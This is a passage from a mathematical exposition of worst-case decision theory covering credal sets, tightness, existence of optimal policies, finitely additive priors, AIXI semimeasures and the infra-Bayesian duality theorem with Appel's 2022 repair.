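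Asilis and colleagues conjecture that the factor can exceed 2 when the labels need not fit any hypothesis in the class and the learner is only compared with the best one. The theorem also fails badly for learners that must output a hypothesis from the class.

For agents with finitely many actions and countably many observations, and a fixed $\gamma < 1$, the lowest achievable worst-case regret for a class of any size is the supremum of the lowest achievable worst-case regrets for its finite subclasses. The proof uses the same reasoning as before. Fix a number $r$. For each environment, the policies with regret at most $r$ form a closed subset of the compact space of policies. Suppose every finite subclass has a policy with regret at most $r$ in all its environments. Then any finitely many of these closed sets have a common point, so by compactness all of them do, and that point is a policy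 with regret at most $r$ in every environment in the class.

With infinitely many actions, the gap can be as large as possible. Suppose the agent names a positive integer $a$ at the first step, and environment $j$ gives a reward of 1 per step forever if $a \ge j$ and 0 otherwise. For any finite set of these environments, the agent can name the largest $j$ and have no regret. For the whole class, every policy has regret arbitrarily close to 1 in some environment, whatever $\gamma$ is. The class is still learnable, because the agent can name larger and larger integers as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

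## What does a worst-case agent need from its set of probabilities?

Sometimes the evidence doesn't single out one probability distribution. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would also rather bet on "yellow or green" than on "red or green". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that the probability of yellow is below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3.

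A credal set does fit them. Let red have probability 1/3 and let yellow have any probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for red and 0 for yellow, but 2/3 for "yellow or green" and 1/3 for "red or green".

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, found the conditions under which an agent's preferences follow this rule. An act $f$ gives an outcome in each state of the world, and its value is

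$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $C$ is a closed convex set of probabilities. Two of their axioms set the rule apart from ordinary expected utility. Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on yellow or green wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, although each bet alone has a worst case of 0. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act never changes which one the agent prefers. A Bayesian agent's preferences survive mixing with any act.

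The minimum in the formula exists only if some distribution in $C$ is worst. An agent that maximises $J$ also needs a best act or policy to exist. This second requirement is much easier to meet.

### Is there a worst distribution?

Suppose the state is a positive integer $n$, an act pays $1/n$, and the agent allows every distribution on the positive integers. The infimum of the expected payoff is 0, because a distribution can put all its probability on an arbitrarily large integer. But every distribution gives a positive expected payoff, so none attains the infimum. The set of distributions is closed and convex, but it isn't tight.

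The agent could rank acts by the infimum of their expected payoffs, even if no distribution in the set attains it. But it could then be indifferent between an act that pays something in every state and an act that pays nothing. This can't happen if the credal set is compact and the payoff is bounded, continuous and positive everywhere, because the lowest expected payoff is then the expected payoff under some member of the set, and so is positive.

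By Prokhorov's theorem, a set of distributions on a Polish space is compact under weak convergence exactly when it is closed and tight. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of optimisation against a worst-case distribution, uses this theorem to check whether the sets common in that field are compact. The largest kind of set contains every distribution on a given closed set of outcomes, and it is tight only if that set of outcomes is compact.

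A bound on the mean can restore tightness. If the agent knows that the mean of $n$ is at most 10, then by Markov's inequality $n$ exceeds $N$ with probability at most $10/N$. The worst distribution for the payoff $1/n$ then puts all its mass on 10, which gives the agent an expected payoff of 1/10.

| Set of distributions on the positive integers | Tight? | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| All distributions | No | Yes |
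| Mean at most 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Mean exactly 10 | Yes | No |
| Total variation distance at most 0.01 from a given $P$ | No | Yes |

The third set isn't closed because its members can converge to a distribution with a lower mean. Let $n$ be 1 with probability $1 - 1/k$ and $9k + 1$ with probability $1/k$. The mean is 10 for every $k$, but as $k$ grows these distributions converge to the distribution where $n$ is certain to be 1. If the payoff is $1 - 1/n$, the expected payoffs tend to 0, but no distribution with mean 10 has an expected payoff of exactly 0.

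The fourth set might describe an agent that trusts $P$ except for a 1% chance of error. It contains every distribution that gives $P$ weight 0.99 and puts the other 0.01 on a single integer, however large, so even a small amount of unrestricted doubt destroys tightness. A Wasserstein ball also limits how far the probability can move. It contains the distributions that result from moving the probability of $P$ by an average distance of at most $r$. On the real line, if $P$ has all but $\varepsilon$ of its probability in $[-N, N]$, then every member of the ball has all but at most $\varepsilon + r/K$ in $[-N-K, N+K]$, so the ball is tight. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) restates an earlier theorem that Wasserstein balls are weakly compact. The tightness argument relies on closed, bounded sets of outcomes being compact, so it fails in infinite-dimensional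 spaces, where the ball of radius 1 around "the zero sequence for certain" contains "$e_n$ for certain" for every $n$.

A compact credal set is still not enough if the payoff jumps the wrong way. Let an act pay $x$ when the state $x$ lies in (0, 1], and 1 when it is 0. The distributions on [0, 1] form a compact set, but the infimum of the expected payoff is 0 and none of them attains it. The payoff has to be lower semicontinuous, and here it jumps upwards at 0. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) reports the same problem for least favourable priors, the priors under which a statistician's lowest achievable expected loss is highest. Such a prior exists for every continuous loss in its setting, but may not exist for a bounded loss on [0, 1] that is only lower semicontinuous. (A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so the direction of the jump reverses too.)

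### Is there a best policy?

Let $E$ be any non-empty set of environments with finitely many actions and countably many observations. Rewards lie in [0, 1] and the discount weights have a finite sum. A worst-case agent ranks policies by

$$W(\pi) = \inf_{\nu \in E} V(\pi, \nu).$$

The section on infinite action sets showed that $V(\pi, \nu)$ is continuous in $\pi$ for each environment $\nu$. Let policies $\pi_n$ converge to $\pi$. For every $\nu$ in $E$, $W(\pi_n)$ is at most $V(\pi_n, \nu)$, so

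$$\limsup_n W(\pi_n) \le \lim_n V(\pi_n, \nu) = V(\pi, \nu).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $\nu$, so it is at most the infimum of the right side over $E$, which is $W(\pi)$. Therefore $W$ is upper semicontinuous, so it attains its maximum on the compact space of policies.

The proof puts no condition on $E$, which need not be tight, closed or convex, or contain a worst environment. By the same argument, some policy minimizes worst-case regret, because regret in each environment is continuous in the policy and a supremum of continuous functions is lower semicontinuous.

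An agent that ranks policies by their *best* case is not guaranteed to have a best policy. Suppose there is no discounting and environment $j$ pays $1 - 1/j$ if the agent first presses a button at step $j$, and nothing otherwise. A policy's value in environment $j$ depends only on the first $j$ steps, so it is continuous. The best-case agent faces the waiting game and has no best policy. For the worst-case agent, every policy is worth 0, so all policies are equally good.

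Although $W$ attains its maximum, it may not be continuous. Suppose environment $j$ first shows the number $j$, then gives a reward of 1 per step for pressing button 0 and nothing for button 1. Policy $\pi_n$ presses button 1 forever if the first observation is $n$, and otherwise presses button 0. These policies converge to the best policy, "always press 0", but each has worst-case value 0 because $\pi_n$ earns nothing in environment $n$. A Bayesian agent would lose less and less by using $\pi_n$ as $n$ grows, because its prior weight on environment $n$ tends to 0. For a worst-case agent that is unsure which of these environments it is in, acting wrongly after even one possible first observation can reduce the value to 0.

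### Three limits of the argument

The space of policies has to be compact. Suppose the agent chooses a positive integer $a$ once. In one environment, choosing 1 gives a reward of 2 and any other $a$ gives $1 - 1/a$. In the other, choosing 1 gives 0 and any other $a$ gives 1. Each environment has a best action, but the worst-case reward is 0 for $a = 1$ and $1 - 1/a$ for $a \ge 2$, so no action maximizes it.

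The set of environments also has to stay fixed as the policy varies. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's whole policy and gives a reward at the first step. The reward is $1 - 1/n$ if the agent would first press a button at step $n$, and zero if it would never press the button. No policy is best, and discounting doesn't help because the reward arrives immediately. As defined here, an environment responds only to actions the agent has already taken, so the predictor is not an environment. Infra-Bayesianism, whose infradistributions generalise credal sets, is partly meant to handle such predictors.

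If a set $C(\pi)$ of distributions over histories depends directly on the policy, the proof needs another assumption, that whenever $\pi_n$ converges to $\pi$, every distribution in $C(\pi)$ is a limit of distributions from the sets $C(\pi_n)$. Then, for any bounded continuous utility, the limit superior of the worst-case values is at most the expected utility under each member of $C(\pi)$, as before. The predictor violates this assumption at "never press", where the payment drops from nearly 1 to 0.

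Finally, the theorem concerns a plan chosen in advance, which the agent may not want to follow later. Suppose $Y$ is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. The agent will see a variable $X$ before guessing $Y$, but knows nothing about how the two are related. The plan "always guess 1" is right with probability 2/3 however they are related, and no plan guarantees more, because $X$ might be independent of $Y$. If the agent updates every distribution in its set after seeing $X$, the probability that $Y = 1$ could be anything from 0 to 1. It can then guarantee only a 1/2 chance of being right, by tossing a coin.

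*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) shows that this conflict disappears if the set contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for $X$ with conditional probabilities for $Y$ that may come from a different member for each value of $X$. Some plan is then optimal both before and after updating.

### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

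Gilboa and Schmeidler could write a minimum in their formula without assuming tightness because their priors are finitely additive probabilities. *Decision-making under risk* (2023) derives the same kind of formula for bounded sequences of payoffs, again using a closed convex set of finitely additive probabilities on the natural numbers.

The finitely additive probabilities on any set of states form a compact space. Each one corresponds to a list of expectations, with one coordinate for every bounded payoff function. Each coordinate lies in the compact interval between that function's infimum and supremum, so the product of these intervals is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. A list comes from a finitely additive probability exactly when its expectations add up, never fall when payoffs rise, and equal 1 for the constant payoff 1. These conditions define a closed subset of the product, so the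 subset is compact too. This is a case of the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, and the topology is called weak*.

Compactness here means that every open cover has a finite subcover. The distributions "$n$ for certain" still have no convergent subsequence, because for any subsequence some payoff function alternates between 0 and 1 along it. But the extreme value theorem holds for compactness in this sense too, and the expectation of every bounded payoff is continuous by construction. Every non-empty closed set of finitely additive probabilities therefore contains one that minimizes the expected payoff, even if the payoff itself isn't continuous.

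For the payoff $1/n$, the worst probability assigns probability 0 to each integer and probability 1 to the set of all integers. For any $N$, the payoff is at most $1/N$ except on finitely many integers, which together have probability 0. The expected payoff is therefore at most $1/N$ for every $N$, so it is 0. The infimum is now attained, but the agent is still indifferent between receiving $1/n$ and receiving nothing. The enlarged space contains a solution that may not correspond to anything in the original problem, as happens when one adds $\infty$ to the integers.

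### Monotone continuity

Monotone continuity, an axiom Kenneth Arrow used in 1970, rules out such priors. Suppose an agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$, and let $E_1 \supseteq E_2 \supseteq \cdots$ be events with no state common to all of them. Then for any outcome $x$, however bad, there must be some $n$ such that the agent still prefers $f$ to $g$ after $x$ replaces the outcome of $f$ on $E_n$.

For example, if an agent prefers \$100 to \$99, then there must be some $N$ large enough that it also prefers the following act to a certain \$99: it receives \$100 if the state is at most $N$ and nothing otherwise. An agent that allows every distribution on the integers violates this, because the act's worst-case expected payoff is \$0 for every $N$.

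*Monotone continuous multiple priors* (Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2005) proves that an agent that follows the maxmin rule satisfies the monotone continuity axiom exactly when all its priors are countably additive and form a weakly compact set. Arrow had dealt with the case of a single prior.

For a closed set $C$ of priors on the positive integers, these conditions are equivalent to tightness. Suppose first that $C$ is tight. If a sequence of events decreases to the empty set, then for any $N$ the events eventually exclude the integers $1, \ldots, N$, so their highest probability across the priors in $C$ tends to 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler's acts have finitely many outcomes, so their utilities are bounded. Replacing an act's outcome on these events therefore changes its worst-case value by an amount that tends to 0, and a strict preference still holds after the replacement once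 the events are far enough along the sequence.

For the converse, let $f$ have utility 1 for certain, let $g$ have utility $1 - \varepsilon$ for certain, and let $x$ have utility 0. The axiom provides an $N$ such that the agent still prefers $f$ to $g$ after $x$ replaces the outcome of $f$ on all integers above $N$. The worst-case value of the changed act is

$$1 - \sup_{P \in C} P(n > N),$$

so this supremum is below $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, $C$ is tight. The same calculation excludes priors that are only finitely additive, because under each of them the probability of $n > N$ stays above some positive number for every $N$.

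On other spaces, the axiom requires more than tightness, as Hanneke's condition $C_1$ did in the previous section. On [0, 1], every set of countably additive distributions is tight. But if $C$ contains, for every $m$, the distribution that gives the point $1/m$ probability 1, it violates monotone continuity, because each event $(0, 1/n]$ has probability 1 under some of these distributions. The theorem's "weakly compact" refers to a stronger topology than that of weak convergence. The stronger topology makes the expectation of every bounded measurable payoff continuous, while weak convergence guarantees this only for bounded continuous payoffs. A worst-case agent on [0, 1] can therefore either accept a smaller set of priors or consider only continuous payoffs, for which tightness and closure are enough.

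Amarante and Filiz (2004), in *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility*, note that these axioms also imply that one prior in the set gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under any of the others. On the integers, we can build such a prior as a mixture. For each integer that has positive probability under some prior in the set, we choose one such prior, and then we average the chosen priors using positive weights that add up to 1. The set of all distributions on [0, 1] has no such prior, because no distribution can give positive probability to uncountably many points.

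Whether an agent ought to satisfy monotone continuity is a separate question. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage regarded countable additivity as a technical convenience, and it rules out giving every integer the same probability. Arrow thought monotone continuity was a harmless simplification. The bet on \$100 gives some reason to agree with Arrow, since an agent that rejects the axiom may let remote possibilities affect its choices however far out they start.

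### How the range of rewards affects additivity

For an agent with a single prior, countable additivity also depends on which bets the agent must be able to judge. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) consider contracts that pay a reward $x_k$, possibly negative, if outcome $k$ occurs. Their axioms require the agent to find every contract acceptable, rejectable or both. A contract must be acceptable exactly when its reverse is rejectable, and sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts must be acceptable. A contract with no negative rewards must be acceptable, and one that pays a positive reward in every outcome must not be rejectable.

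A worst-case agent can violate these axioms. In Ellsberg's urn, a contract that pays 2 for yellow and costs 1 otherwise has a worst-case value of −1, as does its reverse, so the agent would turn down both.

Agents that satisfy the axioms act on a single set of probabilities, but their additivity depends on the space of contracts:

- If the rewards in every contract tend to 0, the probabilities are countably additive.
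- If the contracts include all bounded sequences of rewards, the probabilities may be only finitely additive.
- If the contracts also include some unbounded sequences, the probabilities can be countably additive again, but they must shrink fast enough.

In the third case, a larger space of contracts gives better-behaved beliefs, because the beliefs must give a finite value to larger rewards. For example, if the contracts include every sequence that grows more slowly than $k$, the probabilities must satisfy $\sum_k k\,p_k < \infty$, so the outcome number has a finite mean. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter choose the first case. They assume that the reward for guessing a program tends to 0 as the number of the true program grows, though they say this isn't strictly necessary.

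To show what can go wrong with bounded rewards, Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that values a contract at a Banach limit of its rewards, which extends the ordinary limit to all bounded sequences. The agent accepts a contract if this value is at least 0. As stated, the example violates their own axioms, because the agent would accept a contract that loses $1/k$ in outcome $k$. This contract loses something in every outcome, but its limit is 0. We can repair the example by having the agent use the sign of $\sum_k 2^{-k} x_k$ when the Banach limit is 0. The agent then rejects a contract that pays a million in outcome 1 and costs 1 in every other outcome, but accepts it if the costs stop after any finite number of outcomes.

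Requiring monotone decisions excludes such agents. Replacing a contract's rewards with 0 from some outcome onwards must not change the agent's decision, provided the cut comes late enough. Agents with monotone decisions have countably additive probabilities even when the contracts include all bounded sequences.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI's mixture has to include hypotheses that stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can identify all of them. AIXI's beliefs therefore form a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of a history's possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the history itself. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, so that a semimeasure represents a credal set called the core, which contains every probability distribution that gives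 each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In effect, the missing probability at each history can be divided among its continuations in any proportions.

Suppose a semimeasure $\nu$ gives observation 0 probability 0.5 and observation 1 probability 0.3, and that their utilities are 1 and 0.4. In the worst case the missing 0.2 goes to observation 1, so the value is $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.4 = 0.7$. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this with a Choquet integral, which for non-negative utility is

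$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db.$$

Here $\nu(u \ge b)$ is 1 for $b$ up to 0.4, because both observations qualify, and 0.5 for $b$ between 0.4 and 1. The integral is therefore also $0.4 + 0.6 \cdot 0.5 = 0.7$. If the missing probability meant death with utility 0, the value would be 0.62. If the agent rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, the value would be 0.775. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling might be better.

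They state that the Choquet integral equals the minimum expected utility over the core for every bounded measurable utility function. This can fail if the core contains only countably additive probabilities. For example, if a semimeasure makes no predictions, its core contains every distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. If the utility is $1/n$ when the first 1 comes at step $n$, and 1 when no 1 ever comes, the Choquet integral is 0, but every countably additive distribution gives a positive expected utility. We can restore the minimum either by allowing finitely additive probabilities or by requiring continuous utility, as Wyeth and Hutter do for their agent. Continuity is enough because the space of histories is compact.

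The credal interpretation agrees with the usual value of AIXI when rewards are non-negative and a reward of 0 is possible, because the worst continuation then pays nothing forever. It can reverse the agent's choice when the lowest possible reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Under the usual definition, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Under the credal interpretation, the interaction never ends, and after the program stops the worst case still pays 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth

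$$\sum_{t \ge 1} 2^{-t}\left(1 + 2^{-t}\right) = \frac43,$$

so the agent prefers the action that, under the other interpretation, would probably kill it at the first step or soon after.

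## How was infra-Bayesianism extended beyond compact spaces?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) began to publish infra-Bayesianism, a theory of worst-case agents, in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as a remedy for hypothesis classes that leave out the truth. An earlier section described a Bayesian agent that considers only two coins, with chances of heads 1/4 and 3/4, and never settles on either when the coin is fair. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold the hypothesis "at every toss, the chance of heads is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4", which is true of the fair coin but still rules a lot out. An environment too complicated to describe in full can satisfy a hypothesis that describes part of it.

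Kosoy and Appel first developed infra-Bayesianism on compact spaces, then extended it to Polish spaces such as the integers by adding a condition called compact almost-support. In 2022 Appel found that the proof of the main theorem was invalid, then rebuilt that part of the theory.

### Measures with added constants

An infradistribution generalises a credal set. It is a set $H$ of pairs $(m, b)$, where $m$ is a measure whose total mass need not be 1 and $b \ge 0$ is a constant. The value of a bounded continuous payoff $f$ is

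$$h(f) = \inf_{(m,b) \in H} \big(m(f) + b\big),$$

where $m(f)$ is the integral of $f$. If every measure has mass 1 and every constant is 0, this is the ordinary worst case over a credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which applies the theory to finite problems, singles out the constant as the difference from credal-set methods.

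The constants are included for updating. The agent from the previous section sees $X$ before guessing $Y$, which is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0, and whose relation to $X$ is unknown. The agent plans always to guess 1, but after updating every distribution in its set, it prefers to toss a coin.

Let $X$ be 0 or 1, and suppose the agent sees $X = 1$. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the mass that each distribution $P$ gave to $X = 1$, without scaling it up to 1. It adds a constant for what its plan would have earned if $X$ had been 0, namely $P(X=0, Y=1)$. Guessing 1 then has value

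$$P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=1) = \tfrac23$$

under every $P$. A coin toss has value $\tfrac12 P(X=1) + P(X=0, Y=1)$, which falls to 1/3 if $X$ always equals $Y$. So the agent still wants to guess 1. A final rescaling gives the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1 again, which doesn't affect the ranking. *Infra-Bayesianism*, the index page of Kosoy and Appel's posts, mentions that the theory leads to an implementation of updateless decision theory, in which agents stick to the policy that looked best in advance.

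### Two descriptions of one object

One can also start from the functional $h$ and forget the set. On a compact space, Kosoy and Appel require $h$ to be:

- monotone, so that a payoff that is at least as high everywhere has at least as high a value;
- concave, so that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values;
- normalised, with $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$;
- Lipschitz, so that $|h(f) - h(g)|$ is at most a fixed multiple of the largest difference between $f$ and $g$.

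Their duality theorem matches these functionals one to one with the closed, convex, suitably normalised sets of pairs that contain $(m, b')$ whenever they contain $(m, b)$ and $b' > b$.

To construct the set $H$ from the functional $h$, let $H$ contain every pair $(m, b)$ for which $m(f) + b \ge h(f)$ for all $f$. Each pair defines an affine function lying on or above $h$. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a continuous concave function is the infimum of the affine functions above it. Because $h$ is monotone, the linear parts of the affine functions above $h$ are never negative on non-negative payoffs. On a compact space, the Riesz representation theorem represents each linear part as a measure, so the infimum over $H$ equals $h$.

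The last step fails on the integers, where a linear functional on bounded payoffs may correspond to a finitely additive probability that gives each integer probability 0.

### Compact almost-support

For Polish spaces, Kosoy and Appel added a fifth condition. A functional has compact almost-support if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a compact set $K$ such that, whenever $f$ and $g$ agree on $K$,

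$$|h(f) - h(g)| \le \varepsilon \sup_x |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

Changing a payoff outside $K$ can then change its value only slightly. The corresponding condition on the set $H$ is that its measures, ignoring their constants, all lie in one compact set.

For a credal set on the integers, compact almost-support is equivalent to tightness. If every distribution in the set gives the integers above $N$ a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, then changing a payoff there by at most $d$ changes its expected value by at most $\varepsilon d$. Conversely, the constant payoff 1 and the payoff that is 1 up to $N$ and 0 afterwards have worst-case expected values that differ by the largest probability any distribution in the set gives to the integers above $N$. Compact almost-support makes this difference tend to 0 as $N$ grows, so the set is tight.

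### A functional that comes from no set of measures

In April 2022 Appel published a counterexample to a step in the duality proof. On the positive integers, let

$$h(f) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} f(n).$$

This functional meets all four basic conditions. Let $f_N$ be 0 on the integers up to $N$ and 1 on all later ones. Then $h(f_N) = 1$ for every $N$, although the $f_N$ decrease to the constant function 0 and $h(0) = 0$.

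Suppose a set $H$ of pairs $(m, b)$, each a measure and a constant, produced this functional. Since $h(0) = 0$, some pair in $H$ has $b < 1/2$. For this pair, $m(f_N) + b \ge 1$ for every $N$, so $m$ always gives the integers above $N$ a mass of more than 1/2. But that mass must tend to 0 as $N$ grows, because $m$ is finite and countably additive, so no such $H$ exists.

The limit inferior is the lowest expectation over all finitely additive probabilities that give every finite set probability 0. The original proof measured the distance between payoffs by their largest difference, and expectations under these probabilities are continuous in that topology. Orrillo and Rosas Bazán (2014), in *Hyperopic Strict Topologies on l∞*, construct a topology on the bounded sequences that instead excludes the countably additive measures, since its continuous linear functionals are exactly the purely finitely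 additive ones.

The limit inferior does not depend on a function's values on any finite set of integers, so it lacks compact almost-support and is not an infradistribution on the integers. The counterexample therefore shows only that the basic conditions are not enough to get a set of measures.

With the fifth condition, the gap closes quickly on the integers. Let $\varphi$ be the linear part of any affine function $\varphi(f) + b$ that lies above $h$. Apply it to the payoff that is 0 up to $N$ and $-\lambda$ afterwards. By compact almost-support, this payoff has value at least $-\varepsilon\lambda$ once $N$ is large enough, so

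$$-\lambda\,\varphi(\{n > N\}) + b \ge -\varepsilon\lambda, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \varphi(\{n > N\}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{b}{\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, at most $\varepsilon$ remains. The mass that $\varphi$ gives to the integers above $N$ therefore tends to 0 as $N$ grows, so $\varphi$ is an ordinary measure.

### The repaired duality

Appel's repair identifies which functionals come from measures, whether or not they have compact almost-support. It drops the normalisation and requires only that $h(0) \ge 0$ and that $h(f)$ and $h(g)$ never differ by more than the largest difference between $f$ and $g$. A functional that meets the basic conditions comes from a set of measures with constants exactly when it is continuous along decreasing payoffs, meaning that if payoffs $f_i$ decrease to $f$, then $h(f_i)$ decreases to $h(f)$. Functionals that meet both the basic conditions and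 this continuity condition are called inframeasures.

For the easy direction, suppose $H$ produces $h$. Then $m(f_i) + b$ tends to $m(f) + b$ for every pair $(m, b)$ in $H$, so the limit of $h(f_i)$ is at most $m(f) + b$ for every pair, and therefore at most $h(f)$.

For payoffs between 0 and 1 on the integers, the other direction also has a short proof. Given $f$, let $f^N$ agree with $f$ up to $N$ and be 1 afterwards. As a function of the first $N$ payoffs, with later ones held at 1, $h$ is concave and monotone on a finite-dimensional cube, so it has a supporting plane at $f^N$ with non-negative slopes $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ and a constant $b$. For any payoff $g$, the plane's height $\sum_{i \le N} p_i\,g(i) + b$ is at least $h(g^N)$, which is at least $h(g)$. At $f$ the height is $h(f^N)$. The $f^N$ decrease to $f$, so by assumption these heights tend to $h(f)$. The planes together therefore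 give a set of measures that produces $h$.

"Decrease to $f$" must mean that the $f_i$ decrease to $f$ at every point. Appel's definition instead takes $f$ to be the greatest continuous function below all the $f_i$, which can differ from the pointwise limit on [0, 1]. For example, the payoffs $\max(0, 1 - kx)$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, are all 1 at $x = 0$, but the greatest continuous function below all of them is 0. Read literally, the definition would rule out an agent certain that $x = 0$, even though a single measure represents its beliefs. On the integers, every function is continuous, so the two readings agree.

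### Continuity and compact almost-support

Appel then requires full continuity in the strict topology. A sequence of payoffs $f_k$ converges strictly to $f$ if the $f_k$ share a common bound and converge to $f$ uniformly on every compact set. On the integers, this means that the $f_k$ share a common bound and converge to $f$ at each integer.

Strict convergence is exactly what is needed for expectations to converge when beliefs and payoffs change together. Suppose distributions $\mu_k$ converge weakly to $\mu$. On a Polish space they are tight, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some compact set has probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ under every $\mu_k$. The payoffs converge uniformly on that set, and their common bound keeps the contribution from outside it small. Without the common bound, expectations can fail to converge, as with the earlier lotteries that yield $k$ with probability $1/k$.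 If $f_k$ is $k$ at the integer $k$ and 0 elsewhere, its expected value under the $k$th lottery is always 1, although the $f_k$ converge to 0 at every integer.

Appel's central theorem is that compact almost-support, which had looked like an extra requirement for non-compact spaces, is equivalent to continuity in the strict topology for any functional that meets the basic conditions. However, Appel slightly changed the definition of compact almost-support. The compact set $K$ may now depend on a bound $B$ as well as on $\varepsilon$, and $|h(f) - h(g)|$ need only be at most $\varepsilon$ when $f$ and $g$ agree on $K$ and stay between $-B$ and $B$.

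Compact almost-support gives convergence along sequences. Let $f_k$ converge strictly to $f$, with all of these functions between $-B$ and $B$. Given $\varepsilon > 0$, take the compact set $K$ that almost-support provides for $\varepsilon$ and the bound $B + 1$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $f_k$ and $f$ on $K$, which is below 1 for large $k$, and let $g$ be $f_k$ clipped to stay within $\delta$ of $f$. The infradistribution's values at $g$ and $f_k$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because the two functions agree on $K$. Its values at $g$ and $f$ differ by at most $\delta$, because $g$ is within $\delta$ of $f$ everywhere. Its values at $f_k$ and $f$ therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. Since $\delta$ tends to 0 as $k$ grows and $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, the values at $f_k$ converge to the value at $f$.

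On the integers, the converse uses the diagonal argument from the first section. If compact almost-support fails, then for some $\varepsilon$ and $B$, and for every $N$, there are two payoffs bounded by $B$ that agree up to $N$ but differ in value by more than $\varepsilon$. Some subsequence of these pairs converges at every integer, with both members converging to the same limit. Continuity would then make their values converge to the same number, which is impossible because the values in each pair differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

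Continuity also splits into separate conditions for decreasing and increasing sequences of payoffs. The table shows how three functionals behave on the payoffs $f_N$, which are 0 up to $N$ and 1 after that, and on $g_N = 1 - f_N$.

| Functional on the positive integers | Value of $f_N$, which decrease to 0 | Value of $g_N$, which increase to 1 | Comes from measures? | Compact almost-support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
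| Mean, with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n$ | $2^{-N}$, tends to 0 | $1 - 2^{-N}$, tends to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Infimum of $f(n)$ | Always 0 | Always 0 | Yes | No |
| Limit inferior of $f(n)$ | Always 1 | Always 0 | No | No |

Appel's theorem requires the functional to be continuous for increasing payoffs and to come from measures. The second requirement is redundant for functionals defined on all bounded payoffs, because the payoffs that are 0 up to $N$ and $-\lambda$ afterwards increase to 0 as $N$ grows, so the calculation with $\varphi$ works as before.

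### Remote possibilities at a price

The new version of compact almost-support admits functionals that the old one excluded. Let

$$h(f) = \inf_n \big(f(n) + c_n\big),$$

where $c_1 = 0$ and the costs $c_n$ tend to infinity. The agent allows every integer, but a remote one counts against an option only if it is bad enough to outweigh its cost. If $f$ stays between $-B$ and $B$, an integer with $c_n > 2B$ can't be the worst, because $f(n) + c_n$ exceeds $B$ and $f(1)$ doesn't. So only finitely many integers matter for any given bound. Under the old definition, one compact set had to work for payoffs of every size, and here none does. A loss of $\lambda$ at a single remote integer $n$ lowers the value by $\lambda - c_n$, which is nearly all of $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large.

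The original distance between functionals had a similar flaw, even on a space with two points. Let $h_k(f) = \min(f(1), f(2) + k)$. For any fixed payoff $f$, $h_k(f) = f(1)$ once $k$ is large enough, so these functionals should converge to $f(1)$. Kosoy and Appel had divided the difference between two functionals at $f$ by the largest of 1, the size of $f$ and its Lipschitz constant, then taken the largest result over all $f$. With $f(1) = 0$ and $f(2) = -\lambda$, the difference between $h_k(f)$ and $f(1)$ is $\lambda - k$ when $\lambda > k$. For every $k$, the ratio $(\lambda - k)/\lambda$ approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows, so the distance does not tend to 0. Appel's revised distance divides by the square of the size instead. The largest value of $(\lambda - k)/\lambda^2$ is $1/(4k)$, at $\lambda = 2k$, and this tends to 0 as $k$ grows.

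### The infra-Prokhorov theorem

Appel also proved a version of Prokhorov's theorem for inframeasures. If the values of a set of inframeasures at the constant payoff 0 have a common bound, the set is compact exactly when it is closed and its members share their almost-supports. Sharing almost-supports means that for each $\varepsilon$ and $B$, one compact set $K$ works for every member. For single probability distributions, this condition is tightness, so Prokhorov's theorem is a special case.

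On the integers, a diagonal argument gives a convergent subsequence of inframeasures. Only countably many payoffs take rational values up to some $N$ and are 0 afterwards, and the inframeasures have bounded values at each, so some subsequence converges at all of them. Because the inframeasures share almost-supports, cutting a bounded payoff off at a large enough $N$ changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$ under all of them at once, so the subsequence converges at every bounded payoff.

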